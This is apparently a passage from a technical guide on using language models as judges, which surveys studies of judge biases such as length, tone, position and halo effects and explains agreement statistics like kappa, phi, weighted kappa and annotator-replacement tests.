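Wu and Aji tested how much factual errors count when a judge compares whole answers. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, which differed in length, factual errors and language mistakes, and edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed the instructions. The minor factual errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. The major ones included bad advice, such as drinking ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. Two language models and 377 crowdworkers then compared every version with every other in both orders, and 20 people with at least a master's degree judged a sample. The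 judge's prompt listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail as criteria. In a second round, the researchers asked about accuracy separately. These are some of the Elo ratings.

| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers, overall | Experts, overall | GPT-4, overall | GPT-4, accuracy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1200 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1158 |
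| About three minor errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 993 |
| About three major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 794 |
| No factual errors but bad grammar, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 1018 |

In the overall comparison, GPT-4 rated the longer answers with minor errors 110 points above the short correct ones, which corresponds to winning about 65% of the time. When asked only about accuracy, it rated the short correct answers 165 points higher. So GPT-4 could recognise many of the errors, but gave them little weight when it judged the whole answer. Sometimes it noticed major errors in an answer and still preferred that answer to a short correct one.

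The preference for longer answers has some justification, since an invented name in a paragraph of advice about stress does little harm and the prompt asked for detail. Ranking answers with bad grammar below answers with major factual errors is harder to defend. But GPT-4 still judged truth better than the crowdworkers, who rated the answers with major errors above the short correct ones.

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) examined Arena-Hard-Auto, a popular benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of an older version of GPT-4. They changed the prompt so that the judge stated a preference on five criteria as well as overall. Averaged over four judges, the correlation between models' scores on a criterion and their overall scores was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for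 conciseness.

These correlations can't show that style decided the outcome. The judge gave its overall preference and its marks on all five criteria in response to the same prompt, so it may have formed a general impression and marked style to match. A second experiment is more informative because the researchers changed one property of the answers at a time. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite the best-scoring model's answers, but inserted the factual errors by hand, reversing one important fact in each answer. The model's score fell by 8% with bland and repetitive answers, 13% with answers containing a false fact, 63% with answers made as short as possible, and 96% with sarcastic answers.

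Most users would also reject an assistant with an obnoxious tone, so the 96% is not very surprising. The 13% is a surprisingly small penalty for getting an important fact wrong. But the judge was GPT-4o mini, a small model that may have missed many of the errors. The experiment doesn't show whether it failed to detect them or detected them and gave them little weight.

Feuer and colleagues also compared rankings of eight leading models. Arena-Hard-Auto's scores correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena's, where people choose between answers, but at only 0.40 with scores from HELM, a collection of tests with known answers. These correlations are rough because they cover only eight models, and the tests cover different tasks. Still, the correlations suggest that the judge reproduced people's preferences, which would be a problem if people also overlook errors.

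In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers rated model outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and another group checked the same outputs for specific errors. Refusals to answer lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

The researchers then had models write in either an authoritative or a cautious tone, and they checked a sample of the outputs themselves. The error rates, excluding refusals, were as follows.

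| Tone | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The crowdworkers found fewer errors in the authoritative outputs, even though these contained about twice as many errors as the others. The researchers' own checks are imperfect, but only a very large bias in them could explain the difference between 2.2% and 24.6%. A judge that agrees closely with crowdworkers like these has probably learned to trust a confident tone too.

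One remedy is to ask about each quality separately. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google recommended this in October 2026. Its reason was that good formatting or polished writing can raise the scores for unrelated qualities, which is called a halo effect. Wu and Aji's second round supports the advice but also shows that separate questions don't remove the effect. GPT-4's accuracy rating for factually correct answers fell from 1200 to 1018 when they contained bad grammar. Among answers with about three minor errors, the longer ones got 993 for accuracy and the shorter ones got 857.

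People have the same difficulty. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an output written for a different request. The crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request.

### Tone and padding with newer judges

The judges in those experiments are now old. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran the same bias tests on two LLM judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each test takes two answers, one known to be better, and adds a cue that should not matter, such as padding or an invented citation. The researchers define the excess as the share of verdicts that change when the cue is added, minus the share that change when the original prompt is sent again.

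GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but all five 2026 judges penalised it, sometimes so heavily that they rejected the better answer because it was padded. A benchmark that pads only the worse answer would miss this bias, because penalising padding would then make a judge look accurate.

Emotional tone still affected them about as much as it had affected the judges from 2024. Many verdicts changed when the researchers rewrote answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. They also tested eight classifiers of the same kind as Jev, which return probabilities instead of text. When the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical classifier's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The size of that drop may be misleading, because the better answer was only clearer and more coherent than the other, and a fearful or angry tone may have made it less clear.

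The tests of tone and padding compared answers that both reached the correct result, so the tests can't show whether a 2026 judge would still prefer a polished wrong answer to a short correct one. Another test suggests that substance affects the judge's choice when the mistake is visible in the text. When the researchers broke the reasoning in the better answer, the typical classifier's probability of choosing it fell by 83 percentage points. A wrong date is harder to catch, because nothing in the sentence "The canal opened in 1867" reveals the error.

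### Position bias

A pairwise prompt shows one answer first, and the order can affect the judge's choice. Evaluators test for this by swapping the two answers and counting how often the judge changes its verdict. In Wu and Aji's experiment, GPT-4 and Claude-1 tended to prefer the first answer, and the human experts the second. A judge that scores one answer at a time can't have this bias.

In July 2026, Yang, Hou and Yang audited judges of different sizes and generations in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. One test used LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead judges. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32.0% of verdicts for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and between 11.7% and 14.7% for four successive MiniMax models.

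More accurate judges changed their verdicts less often when the order of the two answers was swapped, with a correlation of −0.957 across eight judges. This is partly because, if one answer is truly better and a judge picks a different answer after the swap, one of its two verdicts must be wrong. A judge that changes 14.7% of its verdicts therefore can't be right more than about 92.7% of the time, averaged over both orders.

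Lukassen and colleagues report much less position bias. They subtracted the rate at which a judge changed its verdicts when it received an identical prompt again, which was about 9% for two of the judges on the same set of questions. The remaining excess was at most 6 percentage points for any of their 2026 LLM judges, compared with 37 and 21 for the two judges from 2024. The July audit used different models and questions and did not subtract such changes, although its decoding settings kept random variation low. Position bias has probably shrunk a lot in the leading LLM judges, but an evaluator who uses a small or older one should still expect it. All eight classifiers also had it, despite an instruction to ignore the order.

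The usual precaution is to have the judge compare the answers twice, once in each order. The evaluator can then average the judge's two probabilities, or count a win only if the same answer wins both times and record a tie otherwise. Either method cancels a constant preference for one position. With the second method, a judge whose verdict often changes when the order is swapped will produce many ties, which reflect its inconsistency more than the relative quality of the answers.

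Position bias can also come from the program that reads the judge's replies. The July audit included debates in which two judges exchanged arguments before reaching a verdict. If the program could not read a judge's first reply, it recorded a vote for answer A. The researchers did not keep the raw replies, so they could not tell how many votes for A came from this rule. Debating appeared to raise accuracy by as much as 31.7 percentage points when a weak judge faced a strong one, but the researchers do not treat this as evidence that debate works.

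### Preference cycles

Scores always produce an order, because if answer A scores higher than B, and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C. Pairwise preferences may not produce one, because a judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

This can happen even if the judge follows a sensible rule perfectly. Suppose it prefers whichever answer is better on at least two of three qualities, and three answers about the Suez Canal rank as follows on those qualities.

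| | Accuracy | Completeness | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1869." | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| A long, muddled account that gives "about 1870" | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| The polished paragraph that gives 1867 | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

The bare date beats the muddled account on accuracy and polish. The muddled account beats the polished paragraph on accuracy and completeness. The polished paragraph beats the bare date on completeness and polish. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each result gives all three answers the same strength, so its ratings would show none of the judge's preferences.

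Cycles can also make a ranking contradict the judge's direct comparisons when an evaluator compares every model with one fixed baseline, as Arena-Hard-Auto does. If the muddled account is the baseline, the bare date beats it and the polished paragraph loses to it, so the bare date ranks higher, even though the judge prefers the paragraph when it compares those two directly. Feuer and colleagues assert that preferences over texts are not transitive, meaning that cycles can occur, but they don't report how often. They found that the choice of baseline and the wording of the judge's prompt affected the benchmark's results more than the other choices they tested.

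Random mistakes can also produce cycles, so a cycle doesn't prove that the judge is weighing qualities in this way. Suppose three answers have a true order, and a judge picks the better of any two with probability p, independently each time. It will produce a cycle with probability p × (1 − p), which is 16% for a judge that is right 80% of the time and 25% for one that flips a coin. An evaluator who finds cycles should therefore repeat the comparisons before concluding that the preferences are really circular.

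### When judges make the same mistakes

A majority vote would also easily reduce random mistakes. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. In the July audit, such votes, called juries, hardly helped. With Qwen3-1.7B as the judge, accuracy on LLMBar was 46.3% for one vote, 47.5% for three and 48.2% for five.

The votes were far from independent. The researchers measured this with a correlation that is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if the votes are always all right or all wrong together. It was between 0.94 and 0.97 for repeated votes by the same Qwen judge, and about 0.7 for the MiniMax judges. Their model, which accounts for this correlation, predicts that five votes with a correlation of 0.7 would raise a judge's accuracy from 80% to only about 81%. On LLMBar, the model's predictions were typically off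 by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 points for predictions that assumed independence.

Juries of different models also did worse than independent judges would have. Lukassen and colleagues similarly compared their classifiers with the 2026 LLM judges and found that the prompts that changed one kind of judge's verdict were largely the ones that misled the other. So if several judges prefer the Suez paragraph, the extra votes may add little evidence that it is the better answer.

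Newer judges were not reliably better either. In the July audit, none of the MiniMax releases was clearly more accurate than the one before it, and the best judge depended on the questions. GLM-5.1 did best on LLMBar, MiniMax-M2.7 on a broader set of comparisons, and mimo-v2-pro on a sample of human choices from Chatbot Arena. A model's score can therefore change when the judge is replaced, even if its answers stay the same.

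### Qualities with no right answer

True/false verdicts are still no substitute for scores and preferences. If five drafts of an email are all accurate, a judge that checks facts will pass all five, and the user still has to choose one. LLM judges can make this kind of choice well. In one of Lukassen and colleagues' two sets of questions, both answers were correct and complete, but one was clearer and more coherent. Before the researchers added any cues, the 2026 judges picked the clearer answer between 94% and 98% of the time. The other answer was deliberately made worse using GPT-4-Turbo, so ordinary drafts would be harder to tell apart.

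Many qualities also have no true or false answer. People can disagree about whether a joke is funny or a letter is tactful without anyone being wrong, so an evaluator can only compare the judge with people's opinions. Judges do much worse on some of these qualities. In *Style over Substance*, Samanta, Shohan and colleagues had judges including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash evaluate conversations among several people. The judges' agreement with human judgments was only 0.11 to 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

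*TASTE* tests judgments of whether a research proposal is good, which matter to AI developers who want models to do research. Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Before the discussion, other researchers agreed with one researcher's preference between two proposals only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs of proposals on which one researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and had given scores at least two points apart. For the 92 pairs that remained, they estimate that other researchers would agree with the label 77% of the time.

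The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the label on 60% of the 92 pairs. Random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60% on that many pairs, so this result is only just distinguishable from chance. The other models scored from about 41% upwards, all within that range.

The response format doesn't seem to explain the poor results. Fable 5 got 58% when it scored each proposal separately and the researchers inferred its preference from the scores. Position bias played some part, since swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions in the rubric not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

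A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that both sides had too little time to form a considered opinion. By the reader's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 wrote very little and could not search the web. This is a fair objection to treating the labels as the truth about which proposals are better, but it does less to explain the models' errors, because other researchers predicted the same labels much better after similarly brief reading. More effort did help Fable 5, whose accuracy rose from 48% at the lowest effort setting to 60% at the highest.

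## Measuring agreement with human labels in each format

An agreement figure such as Claude Fable 5's 60% on research proposals means little unless you know how often guessing would match the labels and how often other people would match them. The right statistic also depends on whether the labels are verdicts, preferences or scores. Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers on LLM judges and found that authors almost never explained how they handled ties, abstentions and unreadable replies, although these choices can change the result.

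### Accuracy, kappa and phi

For binary verdicts, accuracy is the share of answers on which the judge's verdict matches the human label. In the first of two tables that Rao and Callison-Burch work through, people label 50 of 100 answers correct. The judge passes 40 of those 50. Of the 50 that people label incorrect, it passes 20 and fails 30. Its verdicts match 40 + 30 = 70 of the 100 labels, an accuracy of 70%.

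Cohen's kappa corrects accuracy for chance. People say "correct" 50% of the time here and the judge says it 60% of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would both say "correct" on 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of answers and both say "incorrect" on 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, so they would match on 50%. Kappa is the improvement over chance as a share of the largest possible improvement:

(0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

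A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

The phi coefficient measures how strongly the two sets of verdicts go together. If TP, FN, FP and TN stand for the numbers of true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives, phi is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FN)(TP + FP)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

For this judge it is 1,000 / 2,449, or 0.41.

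In the second table, people label only 10 of the 100 answers correct. The judge labels 5 of those correct and none of the other 90. The table below compares this judge with one that labels every answer incorrect.

| Judge | TP, FN, FP, TN | Accuracy | Kappa | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First table | 40, 10, 20, 30 | 70% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Second table | 5, 5, 0, 90 | 95% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Always says "incorrect" | 0, 10, 0, 90 | 90% | 0 | undefined |

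The judge that outputs "incorrect" regardless of the answer has an accuracy of 90%, higher than the first judge's. Its kappa is 0 because chance agreement is also 90%. Its phi is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

People's labels can have the same problem. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), three law students checked whether GPT-5.4's analyses of human rights cases contained each of four required steps. The students disagreed on only 11 of 240 judgments, but a version of kappa for more than two graders was 0.14. The researchers call the low value an artefact of very high chance agreement, since nearly every step was present. This is only partly reassuring, because the published figures imply that the three students never all agreed that a step was missing, so there is little evidence that they could reliably spot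 a missing one.

Kappa also changes with the base rate. The first judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%. If it kept both on a set where only 10% of answers were correct, its kappa would fall from 0.40 to 0.16. Kappas from an easy benchmark and a hard one are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same judge.

### Five names for one number

Rao and Callison-Burch show that on binary data, Pearson's correlation, Spearman's correlation, Kendall's tau-b, phi and the Matthews correlation coefficient are all the same number, as long as the judge and the human labelers each use both verdicts at least once. Reporting several of them, as papers often do, therefore adds no evidence.

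For true/false verdicts, Pearson's correlation, Spearman's correlation and Kendall's tau-b all equal phi, which is also called the Matthews coefficient. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and its formula simplifies to phi when "correct" is coded as 1 and "incorrect" as 0. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks. Two verdicts give only two ranks, and replacing 0 and 1 with two other numbers in the same order doesn't change Pearson's correlation. Kendall's tau-b compares the number of pairs of answers that the judge and the people put in the same order (TP × TN) with the number they put in opposite orders (FP × FN). The difference between these counts is the numerator of phi, and the denominators also match.

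Kappa differs only slightly from phi. They have the same numerator (after cancelling a factor of two), but kappa's denominator is the ordinary average of two products, while phi's is their geometric mean. In the first table those products are 2,000 and 3,000. Their average is 2,500, which gives a kappa of 0.40, and their geometric mean is 2,449, which gives a phi of 0.41. An ordinary average is never smaller than a geometric mean, so kappa is never further from zero than phi. The two are equal only if the judge and the people use the label "correct" equally often or if both coefficients are zero.

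The gap between phi and kappa can indicate a lenient or strict judge. Suppose another judge passes all 50 correct answers in the first set and 30 of the 50 incorrect ones. Its accuracy is 70% and its kappa is 0.40, the same as the first judge's, but its phi is 0.50. The gap has grown from 0.01 to 0.10 because this judge passes 80% of the answers, although only 50% are correct.

None of these statistics shows the direction of the errors. If you swap the false positives and false negatives in the first table, accuracy, kappa and phi stay the same, but sensitivity drops from 80% to 67% and specificity rises from 60% to 75%. The direction is often what an evaluator most needs to know, because many judges are too lenient. Publishing the four counts lets readers see it and calculate all the other statistics.

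Evaluators who use rubrics must also decide whether to pool the verdicts on all criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that a pooled kappa can be much higher than the average of the kappas for each criterion. As an extreme case, suppose 80 of 100 answers meet one criterion and 5 of 100 meet another. A judge that always says "met" for the first and "unmet" for the second has a kappa of 0 on each. Across all 200 verdicts, though, it matches 175 labels and has a kappa of 0.75, just because its fixed verdicts reflect which criterion answers usually meet.

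### Abstentions and ties

These statistics need each verdict to take one of two values, but people and many judges can also answer "cannot assess". Rao and Callison-Burch give this example for 100 verdicts on a criterion.

| | Judge: met | Judge: unmet | Judge: cannot assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: met | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Human: unmet | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Human: cannot assess | 5 | 5 | 10 |

There are three common ways to handle the third reply, and each answers a different question.

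| Treatment | Question it answers | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out every case where either abstained | When both commit to a verdict, do they agree? | 71% | 0.42 |
| Count "cannot assess" as "unmet" | Do they agree on which answers clearly meet the criterion? | 70% | 0.39 |
| Keep three categories | Do they agree on all three replies, including when to abstain? | 60% | 0.37 |

The first treatment keeps only 70 of the 100 cases, and those may be the easier ones, so Rao and Callison-Burch recommend always reporting the abstention rate with the agreement. A kappa of 0.7 from a judge that abstains on 40% of cases isn't comparable with the same kappa from one that abstains on 5%.

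The second treatment defeats the purpose of the "cannot assess" option, because a judge that abstains for lack of evidence gets the same credit as one that guesses "unmet". Recoding an abstention as "unmet" also hurts an answer if the criterion earns points, but helps it if the criterion describes a fault. The third treatment leaves open whether confusing "met" with "cannot assess" is as bad as confusing "met" with "unmet". Ordinary kappa treats the two errors as equally bad.

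Ties in pairwise comparisons raise the same problem as abstentions. Suppose the three replies in the first table were "A is better", "B is better" and "tie". Agreement would be 71% with ties left out and 60% with ties as a third category. Some evaluators give half credit when only the judge or only the human calls a tie, which would make agreement 70%. Leaving out ties rewards a judge for calling ties on hard pairs.

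Preferences are binary once ties are removed. If the evaluator also shuffles the answers so that each position wins about half the time in both the judge's and the human labels, chance agreement is 50% and kappa equals twice the accuracy minus one. For example, an accuracy of 80% gives a kappa of 0.6. Because kappa can be calculated directly from accuracy in this case, reporting both adds no information.

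### Right order, wrong level

With graded scores, a judge can agree with people about which answers are better but disagree about how good they are. For example, if people give four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 out of 5 and the judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the judge ranks the answers in the same order as people do but scores each one a point higher.

| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations | 1.00 |
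| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Ordinary kappa | −0.23 |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | 0.71 |
| Intraclass correlation for absolute agreement | 0.77 |

The three correlations ignore a constant difference in level, so they are perfect. Exact agreement and unweighted kappa are very low because they count a miss by one point the same as a miss by four.

Weighted kappa is a compromise. It assigns each disagreement a cost that grows with its size, usually the square of the difference, so a miss by two points costs four times as much as a miss by one. With squared costs it is

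1 − (average squared difference) / (average squared difference if the scores were paired at random)

In the example, every difference is 1, so the average squared difference is 1. Pairing each human score with each of the judge's scores gives an average squared difference of 3.5, so weighted kappa is 1 − 1 / 3.5 = 0.71.

The intraclass correlation divides the variation in scores into three parts: real differences between the answers, differences in the levels graders use, and unexplained variation. The version for absolute agreement is the first part as a share of the total. For these scores, the standard estimates of the three parts are 1.67, 0.50 and 0, which gives 1.67 / 2.17 = 0.77. Another version, for consistency, leaves out the difference in level and gives 1.00 for the same scores, so papers should specify which version they report.

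A constant difference doesn't matter if a developer keeps the top tenth of the answers or ranks models that the judge scores equally generously, but it matters a lot if there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 4, the people in the example would pass one answer and the judge would pass two.

In *VeriWeb* (VeriGUI Team, 2025), OpenAI's o3 scored an AI agent's answers to research questions from 0 to 10, and people rescored 50 of them. The correlation was 0.92, and 92% of the scores were within two points of each other. But of the 30 answers that o3 scored between 2 and 8, people placed 24 in a higher two-point range than o3 had and none in a lower one. The team considers the correlation strong support for the judge, and it is strong support for using o3 to rank clearly good answers above clearly bad ones. But o3's average scores for agents that do middling work are probably too low. The correlation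 also overstates the agreement, because the team sampled equally from all parts of the scale, and widely spaced answers are easy to put in order.

### Exact and weighted agreement on a five-level score

A judge can look good or bad depending on whether agreement is measured as exact or weighted. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu et al., 2026) tested whether models could work out a hidden equation by running simulated experiments. Each equation was a published scientific law with new terms added. GPT-5.4-mini compared each model's formula with the hidden one and scored it on five levels: 0 for an unrelated formula, 0.25 for the relevant variables or trends, 0.5 for the published law, 0.75 for the published law plus most of the new terms, and 1 for the full equation.

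Five experts scored 135 of the same formulas without seeing the judge's scores. The judge matched their majority label on 66.7% of the formulas and was within one level of it on 98.5%, with a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.84. The same judge also gave yes/no verdicts on whether formulas met scientific criteria, with 92% exact agreement and an ordinary kappa of 0.82. Exact agreement was therefore much higher on the yes/no task, while kappa was slightly higher on the five-level one. Either comparison is only weak evidence about response formats, because the tasks differed and a five-level scale allows more small disagreements.

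Huang and colleagues argue that weighted kappa is the appropriate summary because exact agreement treats a near miss like a distant one. This is reasonable in general, but some near misses on this scale matter a lot. The step from 0.5 to 0.75 separates a model that reproduced a published law from one that also found most of the new terms, which is the main thing the test is meant to measure. Weighted kappa gives a mistake there the same penalty as one between 0 and 0.25. It would help to know how often the judge and the experts fell on different sides of that step.

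### Ties in a ranking

Comparing binary verdicts with a human ranking causes another difficulty, because a judge with only two replies must give many answers the same one. Kendall's tau has two common versions that treat such ties differently. Both start with the number of pairs that the judge and the people order the same way, minus the number they order in opposite ways. Tau-a divides this by the number of all pairs. Tau-b divides it by

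√(pairs the judge does not tie × pairs the people do not tie)

Suppose people rank answers a, b and c from best to worst, and the judge accepts a and b and rejects c. It orders two pairs correctly (a above c, and b above c) and ties the third. Tau-a is 2/3, or 0.67. Tau-b is 2 / √(2 × 3), or 0.82.

The judge has made no mistake in either case. Tau-a counts the tie as halfway between a correct order and a reversed one, while tau-b penalizes it less. The difference grows on larger sets. A judge that accepts exactly the better half of a long list gets a tau-a of about 0.5 and a tau-b of about 0.71, and no binary judge could do better on tau-a. Tau-a makes sense if someone will have to choose between a and b, because the judge's verdicts don't help with that choice. Tau-b is fairer for checking whether the distinctions the judge does make are right. In one experiment, which the next section describes,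 the choice between tau-a and tau-b reversed the ranking of response formats.

### People as the yardstick

On a commonly used scale, a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". These cutoffs are the same however difficult the task is. If people agree with each other at a kappa of 0.4, it's unreasonable to expect a judge to reach 0.8. Many evaluators therefore treat agreement between people as a ceiling, and consider a judge good enough if it comes close.

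A judge can agree with human labelers more often than they agree with each other, so the agreement rate between humans is not really a ceiling. Suppose two people each give the correct true/false label to 80% of answers and make their mistakes independently. They will agree with each other on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of answers, but a perfect judge would agree with each of them on 80%.

Evaluators also often compare the judge with a majority label but compare people with each other in pairs, which favours the judge. In the same example, the majority of the three is right 90% of the time, so a judge exactly as good as one person would match the majority on 74% of answers. Two people agree with each other on only 68%, so the judge would look better than a person.

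Huang and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they set the judge's agreement with the majority label beside the agreement between pairs of experts. However, they also report the judge's agreement with individual experts, which is a fairer comparison. That agreement ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 across three kinds of judgment, while pairs of experts agreed at between 0.62 and 0.91, so their conclusion that the judge is about as good as an expert still holds.

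Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, tested LLM judges against people in two steps. They had 54 language models and three human annotators score 1,994 answers against a reference answer, with full, half or no credit. In the first step, a judge passed if its scores correlated at 0.80 or more with the average human score, and 36 judges did. In the second, the researchers averaged each judge's kappa with the three annotators and compared it with the annotators' average kappa among themselves, which was 0.801. A judge passed as "human-like" if it was within one standard deviation of the human average. Of the 36 judges, 23 were human-like. Another four also passed as "super-consistent" because they agreed with people even more than people agreed with each other.

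The second step is useful because it catches judges that order answers well but are consistently harsh or lenient. The count of 27 is less reliable, because the standard deviation comes from just three pairs of annotators and is only 0.02 or 0.03 of kappa in the published results. A tiny difference can therefore decide whether a judge passes. With a cutoff of half a standard deviation, 18 judges would have passed, and with a cutoff of 1.96, 33 would have.

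### Can the judge replace a person?

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test for researchers who need more labels and want to know whether a language model would do as well as another hired person. The test needs at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether that person or the model better matches the remaining people. Suppose three people label an answer "correct", "correct" and "incorrect", and the model says "correct". If you leave out the third person, the model matches both of the others and the third person matches neither, so the model wins. If you leave out the first person, the model and that person each match one of the remaining two, and this draw counts in favour of both.

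For each person, this gives the percentage of items on which the model did at least as well as the person, and the percentage on which the person did at least as well as the model. The model beats that person if its percentage is significantly higher than the person's percentage minus an allowance for the model being cheaper. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people, after a correction for running several tests.

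Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 10 percentage points for crowdworkers, 15 for trained annotators and 20 for experts, because experts cost the most. But this makes the test easiest to pass when the LLM is compared with experts, and people usually hire experts because mistakes are serious. Someone evaluating medical advice might prefer a smaller allowance, whatever the experts cost.

The researchers tried the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024. The results show why a correlation means little on its own. GPT-4o mini's ratings of prompt quality correlated with people's at only 0.46, but the model beat 92% of the annotators. The annotators' own scores on that task correlated at 0.41. Gemini 1.5 Flash's ratings of skin lesion features had a correlation of 0.70, but the model beat only 17% of the annotators, because their own scores correlated at 0.77.

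This test can't be used on the many datasets in which different people label different items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor that can. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the model's, and measures how much agreement among the three labels changes, using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for any number of graders. By default, the model passes if the test rules out, at the usual 5% level, an increase of more than a tenth in disagreement (one minus alpha). The test is therefore stricter when people agree more, allowing alpha to fall from 0.6 to 0.56, for example, but from 0.9 only to 0.89.

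Omar and colleagues ran 18 models on 20 datasets, though not every model could handle every kind of data. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35%. That rose to 47% when each model used the best of up to five prompting methods, but this figure is somewhat generous because extra attempts make it easier to pass by luck. Results depended heavily on the task. Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where people's alpha was 0.90 and substituting any model's labels lowered it to 0.61 or less.

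One dataset, of photographs, had known correct labels, so the researchers could use it to check the test. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but people are 94% accurate at identifying objects in these photographs, and the test may not work as well on tasks where people are often wrong.

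A pass also means little if people barely agree with each other. In simulations, a model that replied at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, because agreement could hardly fall any further. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. Even then, a pass only means that the model is an acceptable substitute for another person from the same pool.

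### When several labels are defensible

All these methods assume that a person's label expresses their whole opinion. But someone asked whether a comment is toxic may think that both "yes" and "no" are reasonable, depending on what counts as toxic. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes forced-choice questions, which allow one answer, from response-set questions, which ask for every answer that could reasonably apply.

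In a hypothetical case, three of ten people think a comment is clearly toxic, three think it clearly isn't, and four would accept either label. If those four all choose "not toxic" when forced to pick, the label becomes "not toxic" by seven votes to three. A judge that answers "toxic" is then marked wrong, even though seven of the ten people would accept that answer. The vote would be the same if all seven were sure the comment wasn't toxic. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice labels can't distinguish such cases, however many people are asked, unless the instructions say what to do when several answers apply.

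This matters more because judges don't all resolve their doubts in the same way, so they can't all match people. The researchers asked language models both kinds of question and estimated how often a model that gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. For the fluency of summaries, the estimates ranged from 10% to 53% across models.

They then ranked eight models as judges on 11 tasks, using both kinds of label. On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small second to last by forced-choice agreement. Mistral Small ranked first by response sets, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions about which comments to filter were 30% less consistent with people's.

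The existing datasets had only forced-choice labels, so Guerdan and colleagues constructed the human response sets in this ranking by assuming various rates at which people would also have accepted the other answer. These rates were within the range they had measured for the models. The choice of question can therefore reverse a ranking under plausible assumptions, but the results don't show that it did so for the people who labelled these comments. Finding out would take fairly little labelling, since in the researchers' simulations 100 items with both kinds of label were almost as useful as response sets for every item.

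The simplest remedy is to add an option such as "maybe" and tell both people and the judge to use it whenever "yes" and "no" are both reasonable. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can collect response sets and compare, for each answer, the share of people who accept it with the share of the judge's repeated replies that do. Whoever uses the judge can then decide how to handle doubtful cases. A children's website might remove every comment that many people could reasonably call toxic, while a political forum might remove only those that nearly everyone would call toxic.

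### Agreement among judges

Human labels are expensive, so evaluators may want to check judges against each other instead. The same statistics work for this, and several of them are again redundant for binary verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch show that Krippendorff's alpha and Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa for several graders, differ by about 0.001 for three judges and 100 items at a typical level of agreement.

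But two judges can agree because both are right or because both make the same mistake, and no agreement statistic can distinguish the two cases. Judges often make the same mistakes, as with the invalid comments on students' programs that all 14 judges passed.

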